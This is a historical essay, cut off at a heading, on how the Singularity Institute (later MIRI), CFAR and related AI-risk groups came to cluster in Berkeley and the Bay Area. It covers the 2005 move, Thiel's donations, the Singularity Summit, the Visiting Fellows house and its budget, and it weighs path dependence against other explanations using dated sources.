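# How early AI risk institutions settled in Berkeley and the San Francisco Bay Area

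## The organisations, the places and the evidence

The San Francisco Bay Area, in northern California, is home to many of the organisations that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them are in or near Berkeley, a university city on the eastern shore of the bay. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or Singularity Institute for short, until January 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher then aged 20, founded it in the Atlanta area in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and settled in Berkeley between late 2010 and 2013. Other groups and many people also gathered nearby. It is easier to establish the order in which they arrived than whether they came because of the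 institute or for reasons that would have brought them to the Bay Area anyway.

### From hurrying AI to fearing it

On its history page, MIRI describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", which is nearly the opposite of its goal now. The "Singularity" in its old name is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones, after which the future becomes very hard to predict.

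In *The Plan to Singularity*, written some months before he founded the institute, Yudkowsky (1999) argued for building superhuman AI quickly. He wanted a "seed AI", a program that starts out less clever than a person and keeps redesigning itself until it is far cleverer. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. Fear of extinction was already part of his argument, but he feared nanotechnology most, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. He thought a superhuman AI had to arrive first, so that something would be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the work, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would fund the institute in the long run.

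Sources disagree about when the institute's aim turned to the dangers of AI itself. MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, before the institute moved to California in 2005. The usual encyclopaedia summary links the change to the move, in which case the institute might have changed its aim in California, perhaps under the influence of people it met there.

Documents from the time support the earlier date, though they show a gradual change. The institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, as Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. A longer notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, quoted his statement that the long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" and listed "Friendly AI", meaning the design of AI with benevolent goals, among the subjects under study. Two months later, in the book-length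 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a humanlike or superhuman mind would be helpful or hostile, and how to build a helpful one. In 2001, then, the institute treated safety as a design problem within its project to build such a mind soon.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a precaution, something to do "just to be sure". At some point after writing a paper in 2002, he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards whatever goal it has. On that view, a powerful AI with a carelessly chosen goal would not become decent on its own, and he concluded that the system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity. He wrote that he was not sure what order the events came in, "let alone what year". *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to this group of essays, puts the last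 step in this change of mind in 2003.

The institute's public statements were slower to change. In April 2004 a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), still quoted the institute's description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". By November 2005 the Wikipedia article on the institute, preserved in a blog copy headed *Yudkowsky* (2005), gave the goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and turning it into software. Outsiders soon described the institute in similar terms. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, told readers of the magazine *Reason* that its chief goal was to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Yudkowsky most likely changed his mind in steps between 2001 and 2003, before the institute left Georgia for California, so the move did not prompt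 its worry about AI. Its public statements probably changed to match around the time of the move.

The worry did not end the institute's plan to build AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the reference site Timelines, includes the mission statements from the institute's tax filings. The mission for 2000–2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI. In 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies, and in 2013 it still left open the possibility of building a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

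The institute kept its old name for about ten years after abandoning its old aim. It had run the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, since 2006. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches about new technologies, and agreed to change its name so that the public would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and said it was deliberately vague because researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". By then the institute had also handed its training in reasoning to a new organisation and meant to concentrate on research, so MIRI had a narrower role than the institute had in the previous several years, when it was drawing people in.

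### The people around the institute

Those people came largely through Yudkowsky's writing. Between 2006 and 2009 he published essays, at times almost daily, on human reasoning, decision-making and AI. They first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them as the initial material for LessWrong, a group blog and forum on reasoning and AI. The rationalist community consists of the people who gathered around these essays, the website and its local meetups. By rationality they mean forming true beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals.

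LessWrong was meant partly for recruitment from early on. In its review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being its initials at the time) and said that many participants in its Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of the institute there. That programme, begun the same year, brought recruits to the Bay Area to live and work together, which a website alone gave them no reason to do. Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005, assessed its work on rationality in *The Singularity Wars*, a post written just after the institute changed its name. He judged the work highly successful as a tactic for bringing in researchers and organisers, but a distraction as a strategy for dealing with AI. He thought the institute had recognised this when it spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit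 founded in 2012 that runs workshops on reasoning.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, took its name only in 2011. It later became a major source of money and staff for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. People in the two circles were in contact before the movement had its name. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that its followers had asked several times for its view of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) explains that its writer knew the subject from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. In May 2012, however, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published a long explanation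 of why it did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

### Places and dates

The institute began in Atlanta, across the continent from the Bay Area, but the distance may have mattered little in the early years. The 2005 Wikipedia text describes the institute as "primarily existing as an online entity", and Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on a mailing list.

The South Bay, around San Jose, Santa Clara and Sunnyvale, includes much of Silicon Valley. Stanford University and Palo Alto are a little to the north-west, on the peninsula towards San Francisco. The East Bay, around Berkeley and Oakland, is across the water from San Francisco. Santa Clara is about 45 miles by road from Berkeley, close enough to travel for a conference but too far for casual visits. The institute's reasons for choosing the Bay Area therefore do not necessarily explain why it chose Berkeley.

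Most of the dates below come from Timelines. The entry for the winter of 2010–11 is based on a forum thread, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, in which a traveller planning a visit in January 2011 could not find out where the fellows now lived.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute in the Atlanta area |
| February 2005 | The institute moves to Silicon Valley |
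| May 2006 | First Singularity Summit, at Stanford |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong; the Visiting Fellows programme begins |
| Winter 2010–11 | The programme is on its way from Santa Clara to Berkeley |
| May 2012 | The institute announces the name of CFAR |
| December 2012 | Singularity University buys the Summit |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| October 2020 | MIRI makes public that it may leave the Bay Area |
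| July 2021 | MIRI decides to stay for the time being |

### Path dependence, and three claims

A natural explanation for a cluster like this is path dependence, in which early, partly accidental choices make later choices in the same direction easier or more attractive. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Once typists had learned the layout, manufacturers had reason to build for it, which gave new typists reason to learn it. Clusters of organisations can grow in the same way. A first employer attracts people with a particular interest, their presence attracts a second employer, and soon anyone who sets up elsewhere is at a disadvantage.

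"Path dependence" is also used loosely to mean only that history matters, which is true of nearly everything and explains very little. The stronger sense requires a mechanism by which each arrival made the place more valuable to the next. An alternative explanation is that people may have kept choosing the Bay Area because it was the best option all along, in which case an accident at the start changed nothing. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously because the area has AI companies, rich donors and two famous universities.

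With that in mind, it helps to separate three claims:

1. The Singularity Institute and CFAR were in the Bay Area before the other AI risk groups.
2. Later groups came because these two were there.
3. Without them, the later groups would have gone somewhere else.

Incorporation papers, leases, event notices and newsletters that give dated addresses can settle who was in the Bay Area first, provided someone can verify the dates. The answer also depends on which kinds of organisation one counts. The Singularity Institute was the first organisation devoted to AI risk, but it moved into a region that already had a futurist scene, which included some of its own supporters. The Foresight Institute, which focused on nanotechnology and other future technologies, was already in Palo Alto, and at its gathering there in spring 2001 a special interest group met to discuss the Singularity.

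Showing that later groups came because of the early ones requires evidence that founders or recruits cited the institute, CFAR or the people around them as a reason for choosing where to live. Statements made at the time are stronger evidence than later recollections. Shared staff, offices and funders also help, but they cannot by themselves explain why a group came, because such ties can form after it arrives.

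The claim that these groups would have gone elsewhere without MIRI is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what the Bay Area would have been like without it. Suppose a founder chose Berkeley in 2016 because most of the people she wanted to hire had moved there to be near MIRI. If MIRI had stayed in Atlanta, she might still have opened the same office in San Francisco, to be near the AI companies. Useful evidence would include where groups with similar needs but no ties to MIRI settled, which cities founders considered and rejected, and whether any groups tried to leave. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford University in 2005, worked on many of the same questions, so AI risk research could develop outside California, but this doesn't show where the groups that chose Berkeley would otherwise have gone.

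### The evidence and its weaknesses

No single kind of record bears on all three claims, and each has a characteristic fault.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Announcements and event notices | Their authors wanted donors and visitors, and seldom mentioned doubts |
| Tax filings, budgets and office records | They fix sums and addresses, and rarely give motives |
| Participant surveys | They miss the people who never came |
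| Organisational histories | Their authors knew how the story turned out |
| Accounts by residents | People who stayed, or who left angry, are the likeliest to write |
| Debates about leaving | Participants may keep their real reasons private |
| Timelines by outsiders | Compilers lean on pages that the participants wrote |

Participants wrote most of this material, and they had reason to think their own organisations important. Their accounts may still be accurate, and they often criticised their organisations, as Fox did. But founders can misremember dates by a year or two, and official histories leave things out. The short history in the Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan goes straight from the institute's founding in 2000 to its standing as a leader in research on AI risks, without mentioning that it originally wanted to speed AI up.

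Early web sources require even more care. The institute's site has had three addresses: singinst.org from 2000, singularity.org from mid-2012 and intelligence.org from February 2013. Singularity University was running singularity.org by August 2013, so an old link may lead to a different organisation. Many early pages survive only in web archives or on other people's servers, and the copies are not always accurate. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) appears in a mailing-list archive with intelligence.org as the institute's address, nine years before the institute used it. Someone evidently altered the text afterwards, probably by replacing the old address throughout. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the same list a press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, that still has the original address, perhaps because it was written as "singinst dot org" and a search for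 the usual form would have missed it.

An altered web address is harmless for most purposes, but an altered place of publication can mislead. The copy of *Creating Friendly AI* now in circulation is a later typeset edition that gives MIRI as the author's affiliation and San Francisco as the place of publication. It is dated 2001, when the institute was still in Georgia. Anyone who relied on that citation would put the first AI risk organisation in the Bay Area four years before it arrived.

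## Announcements and event records: the 2005 move from Atlanta to Silicon Valley

The Singularity Institute was very small before it left Georgia. In its May 2004 bulletin, which went to a mailing list, its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, thanked nine donors for their gifts in March and April. The gifts came to about $9,200, assuming monthly donors paid twice, and $7,000 of that came from Edwin Evans. The institute was looking for someone to match the next $10,000 in donations so that it could pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary". Volunteers met in an internet chat room on Sunday evenings. The institute's telephone number had an Atlanta area code, but Emerson's own had a Missouri one.

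Yudkowsky did not have deep roots in Atlanta. He had moved there from Chicago in about June 2000. In *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?*, Yudkowsky (2000) joked at the time that a driver teleported from a highway in one city to a highway in the other wouldn't notice "until your hubcaps melted". The organisation was so small that it could have moved almost anywhere, so its choice of Silicon Valley needs more explanation than its departure from Atlanta.

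### Whom the institute already knew in California

In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky told the same list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". The institute filled the director's post first, appointing Emerson on 4 March 2004 according to the bulletin, or 11 March according to the 2005 Wikipedia text. He was its second full-time employee, and his job was to raise money and build "a larger and more cohesive community". A month later the institute made Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, its part-time advocacy director.

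Emerson already had contacts at Stanford. According to *Yudkowsky*, the copy of that Wikipedia text, Emerson had worked with the futurist John Smart to organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, a yearly meeting at the university. For the 2005 conference, the Acceleration Studies Foundation (2005), which Smart led, advertised more than 40 speakers and 300 attendees, at $400 a ticket with a discount code.

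Yudkowsky's ties to the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto predated the Singularity Institute. In May 2000 he rushed out a version of his paper *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for a Foresight gathering. A year later, notices on Foresight's website gave his title as "Senior Associate", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also held. In one notice, Yudkowsky invited readers to discuss his draft on Friendly AI at the next gathering. He spoke at another gathering in 2003. When the Singularity Institute set up an advisory board in October 2004, its first two members were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson, Foresight's vice president for policy. Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research against ageing, joined later that year.

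The institute's supporters were mostly futurists and transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Much of that community was online and not based in any one city, but parts of it were in the Bay Area, which also had a university and some very rich people. The institute's earliest known dealings with each of these three groups were several years apart.

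| Group or person in the Bay Area | Earliest known dealing with the institute or its staff | Before the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | May 2000, Yudkowsky's paper for its gathering | Yes |
| Accelerating Change Conference | Emerson's work on the first one, before March 2004 | Yes |
| Existing donors and supporters | Undated; mentioned in autumn 2005 | Probably |
| Audiences at Stanford | Talks on AI and existential risk in 2005, month unknown | Unclear |
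| Peter Thiel, technology investor | December 2005 | None known |
| Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and Stanford Transhumanist Association | April 2006 | None known |

The institute had known the local futurists for years before it moved, but records of its dealings with Thiel and with Stanford as an institution begin only after it arrived. Emerson and Yudkowsky may well have met Thiel or the Stanford people earlier without anyone writing it down.

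### Who arrived, and when

Timelines dates the move to 2 February 2005. The institute's own announcement is quoted in a footnote to *The SF Bay Area*, a reference page on LessWrong, from a February 2006 archive of the institute's news page. It says that the institute "has moved to Silicon Valley" and that Emerson and Anissimov "are both located in the Bay Area", along with Yudkowsky "(since February)". That date applies only to Yudkowsky, not to the institute's move. "Since February" would also be an odd phrase to use on the second day of the month, so someone probably wrote or revised the notice later in the year.

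The Wikipedia text is the best source for the other two men. According to it, Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to Santa Clara in February, and Anissimov moved to Santa Clara in August, when the institute hired him full-time. Emerson had a Californian address by 30 August 2005, when he offered signed advance copies of Kurzweil's new book to anyone who gave $200 and signed off with a post-office box in Palo Alto (Emerson 2005, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*). He was still using the box two years later, so the address doesn't show that the institute had an office there.

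Only Anissimov's whereabouts remain unclear. The records are consistent if the institute wrote its announcement after August. If it wrote the announcement earlier, he must have lived elsewhere in the Bay Area before he went to Santa Clara, which would mean the institute moved to a region where one of its three staff already lived.

### The stated reasons

According to the announcement, the move should help the institute "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators". The word "stay" implies that some donors were already there. The Wikipedia text states outright that "dozens" of donors and supporters lived in the area, and that this gave the institute a "strategic advantage". Someone sympathetic to the institute probably wrote that text, and the number looks high for an organisation that had thanked nine donors for two months' gifts, though it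 also includes supporters who gave nothing. The 2004 bulletin lists the donors' names but not where they lived, so it doesn't show how many were in the area.

Neither text mentions AI companies or Stanford's computer scientists, unless "collaborators" was meant to include them. The institute based its 2005 case for Silicon Valley on people who already sympathised with it.

The announcement also contains nothing about other places. The institute had a charitable branch in Canada, a researcher in Britain and an adviser at Oxford, but without minutes or private letters from the time, nobody can tell whether it chose Silicon Valley after comparing several cities or simply because Emerson wanted to go there. The choice was not eccentric, since the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had no stake in AI risk, moved from Florida to San Francisco about three years later.

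### Thiel's money

The first reason for the move seemed to prove sound within a year. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and he ran Clarium Capital, a hedge fund in San Francisco. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the institute up to $100,000, and other donors gave enough to claim all of it. In 2004 the institute had taken three months to raise $35,000. Thiel joined its advisory board on 13 February 2006. In May 2007 he backed a second matching drive, for $400,000, to fund research on AI that could safely improve itself, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). He, and later his foundation, supported the institute until 2015.

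When Bailey asked Thiel in *'Technology Is at the Center'* why he supported the institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He wanted to fund work that might take 20 to 40 years to produce results, which he thought companies, governments and universities all neglected. He did not say he gave because the institute was nearby. Emerson gave a similar explanation when he wrote to Fight Aging!, a life extension blog, to correct its claim that he had won Thiel over. An update to the blog's post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quotes him as attributing Thiel's involvement partly to the institute's "vision and objectives" and especially to Yudkowsky's work. Much of that work was on the web, so Thiel could have read it from anywhere.

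Thiel also gave to groups far from San Francisco. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, de Grey's anti-ageing charity in Springfield, Virginia, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). The pledge was 35 times his first matching gift to the Singularity Institute.

None of this rules out an effect of the move. A donor asked why he supports a cause will talk about the cause, and may leave out the dinner or mutual friend that led him to it. Thiel moved in circles that the Singularity Institute could join much more easily from Santa Clara than from Atlanta. Bailey first met Thiel in September 2007 at a party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, where perhaps 100 guests had gathered for the opening of that year's Singularity Summit. Remarks by Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, in Foresight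 Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* show that Thiel also gave money to Foresight at some point. Peterson had advised the Singularity Institute since 2004, so she could have introduced Thiel to it, but this is a guess.

The donation totals also can't separate the effect of the move from the effect of Emerson's appointment, because he had been in post for less than a year when the institute relocated. Fight Aging! wrote that, since he took over, the institute had changed from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group. The $35,000 drive came before the move, and a competent fundraiser would probably have brought in more money in Atlanta too.

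Distance did not deter a later donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In December 2010, he joined Evans in offering to match up to $125,000. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Tallinn explained that he had found no organisation "on my side of the planet" that took the problem as seriously, and so thought this one worth following "across 10 time zones". But the institute was much better known by then than in 2005, and an obscure group may have more need to meet donors in person.

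The most likely explanation is that the move helped the institute meet Thiel sooner and see him more often, and that he gave because the subject interested him. The evidence that the move had even this modest effect is circumstantial. Only Thiel could say whether he would have given to an institute in Atlanta, and even his answer might not be reliable.

### Slower going with recruits

Finding team members took longer. In May 2004 the institute said that finding programmers to build a Friendly AI was a top priority, and it had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky. In April 2006, more than a year after the move, Emerson wrote in the comments under the Fight Aging! post that he disliked the shortage of money and "the lack of numerous, exceptional, sufficiently informed minds" working on Friendly AI, although he also mentioned new hires.

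A few collaborators may have come through Stanford. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that Marcello Herreshoff, who took a mathematics degree there, worked with the institute occasionally from 2007, but it does not explain how they met. Recruitment on a larger scale began with LessWrong and the Visiting Fellows programme in 2009. LessWrong reached readers everywhere, so the institute's visibility to them did not depend on its being in Silicon Valley.

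### The Summit at Stanford

The move most clearly affected the institute's events. The first Singularity Summit took place in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006 and was free to the public. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationships between people and computers, hosted it, and Thiel and Emerson moderated. The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded in April lists six co-sponsors, including the Singularity Institute, Thiel's Clarium Capital and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two first-year students had started in 2004.

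Some speakers already had ties to the institute. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Peterson were its advisers, and Smart had worked with Emerson on Accelerating Change. Others were local, such as the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and Sebastian Thrun, director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose team had just won a $2 million race for driverless cars. The university's name and hall helped a fringe idea reach an audience that a tiny charity could hardly have gathered alone. Todd Davies, the programme's associate director, was careful not to endorse the idea, noting in the release that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity and others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

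Accounts of who started the Summit changed over time. In April 2006 Emerson told Fight Aging! that "this isn't an SIAI event" but a Stanford one, which the institute only co-sponsored. In August 2007 *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) quoted Emerson as saying "I have created the summit". The following year's press release, shared in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. MIRI's page about the Summit lists the founders as MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel, and neither list includes Stanford.

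The institute had reason to emphasize Stanford's role in 2006 and its own role later. The first press release gives Emerson's telephone number for general enquiries about the "Stanford event", which suggests that he did much of the work from the start. So Stanford probably supplied the venue and respectability, while Emerson supplied the initiative. He could have taken the same initiative at a university in Georgia, but his Accelerating Change contacts were at Stanford.

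### Five years in the Bay Area, two in New York

The Summit left Stanford after its first year, but four of the next six were held in the Bay Area. Timelines lists the dates of all seven main Summits, and *Singularity Institute* (2011), a later copy of the Wikipedia article, gives the venues for 2007 to 2010. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the seventh Summit, places it in San Francisco.

| Date | City | Venue, where known |
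|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Memorial Auditorium |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Palace of Fine Arts |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Montgomery Theater |
| 3–4 October 2009 | **New York** | 92nd Street Y |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Hyatt Regency |
| 15–16 October 2011 | **New York** | |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | |

The early Summits were cheap to attend. Emerson charged $50 for two days in 2007, including lunches, and said such a conference would normally cost hundreds of dollars. He wanted a large audience, and a low price suits people who live nearby and don't need to pay for a flight and a hotel. The 2008 release included a boast about attracting "a unique audience to the Bay Area", which suggests that the organisers also hoped people would travel there.

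In 2009 the Summit went to New York. Emerson had left the institute early that year, and Michael Vassar had become president. The dates alone don't establish that the changes of city and president were connected. From then on the Summit alternated between the coasts.

The institute does not seem to have depended on the Bay Area for its audience or speakers, since there is no sign that its New York years went badly. MIRI claims on its page a regular attendance of more than 800, without separating the cities, and the 2009 programme was longer than the one before it. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel all spoke in New York in both 2009 and 2011. Thiel, the institute's best-known backer, was willing to cross the country to take part. In 2009 he also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey, chaired by Vassar, where, according to The New Atlantis, he talked about joining the effort to "save the world".

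One of the institute's main activities was a public conference with famous speakers, and it could hold this on either coast. That is evidence against a strong form of the claim that the institute needed to be in the Bay Area. It is weaker evidence against the reasons the institute gave in 2005, because keeping up with donors and finding collaborators goes on all year, and a two-day event in Manhattan shows little about whether a handful of staff could do that work from there. The institute did not move to New York, and the conference returned to San Francisco every second year, so New York added an audience without replacing the old one.

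### Selling the Summit

Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit. The institute would still co-produce the event in some later years. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", separate from the money for its daily running costs. Fox approved of the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute and had more in common with Singularity University.

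In that month's newsletter, the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, described the sale as part of a change of purpose. He wrote that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and that it now had enough supporters that qualified researchers were available to hire, "if we can afford to hire them". The 2005 announcement had cited both donors and team members as reasons for moving. By his account, the institute had since found potential staff but was short of the money to employ them.

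He did not say how many of those people lived nearby, or how many had come through the Summit rather than LessWrong. But the institute had already begun to bring them together. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and two other mathematicians spent a week working on a Friendly AI problem at its headquarters, by then in Berkeley.

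## Housing, budget and office records: from Santa Clara to Berkeley, 2009 to 2013

The mathematicians met at the institute's Berkeley headquarters for a week of work in November 2012. Three years earlier, the institute had been asking people to move in. After a trial with summer interns in 2008, it brought 15 LessWrong readers together for the summer of 2009. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) described their quarters as "a big house in Santa Clara" with whiteboards. The house was almost certainly 3755 Benton Street, the address the institute gave for the fellows' house in 2010.

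### The house on Benton Street

Salamon, a researcher who did much of the institute's recruiting, announced in a December 2009 call for fellows that the summer gathering would become a year-round programme, which fellows could join at any time. The institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, the flight, but offered no stipend. By May 2010, when it published *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, stays ran from a week to three months. Applicants emailed Salamon a CV and a few sentences about why they wanted to come.

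She deliberately made it easy to apply. Several capable people had never got in touch because they doubted they were good enough. She wrote, "Let us be the one to say 'no'," because she thought losing a good candidate was much worse than reading one more application.

The offer covered lodging but not lost wages. One reader replied that a month without pay would be hard to manage, and another did not expect to have enough free time until a year and a half later. The offer therefore suited students and people between jobs, who could also stay on most easily if they liked the place.

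Another reader wondered why the institute recruited from LessWrong, "a predominantly amateur talent pool", rather than from companies such as Google, Intel and IBM. Intel had its headquarters in Santa Clara. Although the institute had moved to Silicon Valley, it was now flying in blog readers, so the local technology industry had little effect on whom it recruited, though it had more effect on what some of them did afterwards.

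The fellows worked on the institute's current projects. The LessWrong version of Salamon's notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, lists research on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as well as editing and publicity for The Uncertain Future, a website that turned visitors' guesses about future events into forecasts. Other fellows helped prepare the Singularity Summit. Fellows were largely free to choose their own tasks, which some newcomers found difficult. In spring 2010, the house began using a points system to show which projects the institute valued most.

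### How readers became residents

Mike Blume's path is the best documented. He was studying for a doctorate in particle physics at Santa Barbara when a web comic led him to Reddit, where people were linking to Yudkowsky's essays. He began to write for LessWrong. Then Salamon passed through Santa Barbara and proposed a meetup. The next day she argued to him that billions of people could die, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it was worth as much as saving millions outright. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence and went to Santa Clara for the summer of 2009. He was still there when Kaj Sotala interviewed him the following spring (*Travel diary, days 38-47*), and he no longer thought of himself as a doctoral student.

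The essays had prepared Blume to move, but he did so only after a conversation in person and an offer of somewhere to live. Looking for a way to be useful in the house, he helped with a paper, decided that others were better at writing them, and took over the computer network instead. Only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his licence at 24 to help. He enjoyed the company and liked being able to feed ten people from one pot.

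By the time of the interview he was an intern at a start-up that Rolf Nelson, another member of the circle, was building in the sunroom. He was also looking for a permanent programming job in Silicon Valley, and reckoned that a steady salary would let him cover food and housing for two or three full-time interns. If he did so, one recruit's local wages would have paid for the next recruits to come, which is the sort of mechanism that path dependence requires. He did not yet have such a job, so the interview is evidence only that he had the plan.

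Luke Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he was living in Los Angeles and assumed he "wasn't special enough" even for an unpaid fellowship. Louie Helm, a volunteer who later joined the staff, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April 2011, after the institute had left Benton Street. Within nine months of first getting in touch, he had gone from intern to researcher to executive director.

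The move also changed his mind about academic publishing. In March 2011 he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals, but after he arrived he came to think it was right to spend little effort on them, because of the delays and the time revisions took. Perhaps he had learned things that were hard to learn from outside, or had absorbed the views of the people around him. Either would help explain why the institute wanted recruits on site.

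Daily contact helped the existing staff too. Yudkowsky was struggling to write a book on rationality without the steady feedback his blog had given him, and he came to the house to see whether an audience would help. He then asked Sotala, a fellow since early April 2010, to sit with him while he wrote. On the first day they tried this, Yudkowsky beat his record for words written, and he asked Sotala to come back.

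Many fellows went home after their stay. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of his holiday at the 2009 programme, where he worked on papers and the Summit's website, and left with some projects unfinished. Another visitor stayed for a month, proofread other people's work, helped with a grant application and drafted a paper. He enjoyed his stay.

At least one early fellow besides Blume joined the institute for longer. Peter de Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009 and a research fellow by February 2011. These cases show how a reader could become a resident, but no known list shows how many fellows settled in the Bay Area. Blume thought that one of the programme's main purposes was to "seed" a community of capable people who would go on working on the problem. By that standard, the Swedish developer counted as a success without having to live in California.

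### What the programme cost

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, and others from the institute. They told him that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and that the institute spent around $500,000 a year. The fellows programme therefore cost about $180,000 a year, or about 36% of the budget. The four full-time employees they listed earned $226,000 between them: about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and $36,000 for Salamon.

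It is less clear how much of the $15,000 went on housing and food. Karnofsky's notes contain two incompatible accounts of the pay. In one, every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. In the other, only Murray, de Blanc and a third man, Steve Rayhawk, received it. The second fits Salamon's notice, in which she ruled out a stipend. If it is correct, the three men's payments totalled $4,500 a month, leaving $10,500 a month, or $126,000 a year, for room, board and anything else the programme bought.

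The institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year. Thiel, who had first donated five years earlier, gave $250,000 of this, or between 36% and 50%. His gift would have covered the whole fellows programme with $70,000 left over.

Murray and his colleagues said that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". Donors other than Thiel had contributed between $250,000 and $450,000. If "almost" means close to $180,000 a year, then fellows and the people they brought in supplied roughly 40% to 70% of that money. A single wealthy donor recruited through the programme could have made the claim true. Alternatively, the institute may have counted donors who had visited the house but would have given anyway, or added up gifts from more than one year. Karnofsky's notes contain no breakdown, and Murray had good reason to judge the programme favourably because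 he ran it.

The institute later disowned the interview. In December 2011 Louie Helm (2011) asked readers for money in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, and one of them pointed to Murray's statement that the institute had no immediate plans for additional funds. Helm replied in the comments that Karnofsky himself had chosen Murray, and that Murray was only running a student summer programme and knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs.

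Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. A donor and Justin Shovelain, another member of the institute's circle, were also at the meeting. Karnofsky sent his notes to Murray, who asked him to check them with Willey and Vassar, and both supplied corrections. Helm's guess that nobody senior had seen the notes was evidently wrong.

The figures are rough because Karnofsky and the institute agreed to publish them as estimates without correcting each one. Willey added an exact figure, gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009, and expected the 2010 total to be higher. This suggests that income for the year was near or above the top of Murray's range, and that Thiel's share was therefore closer to a third than a half. Murray was the person most likely to know the cost of the programme.

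### The argument for somewhere cheaper

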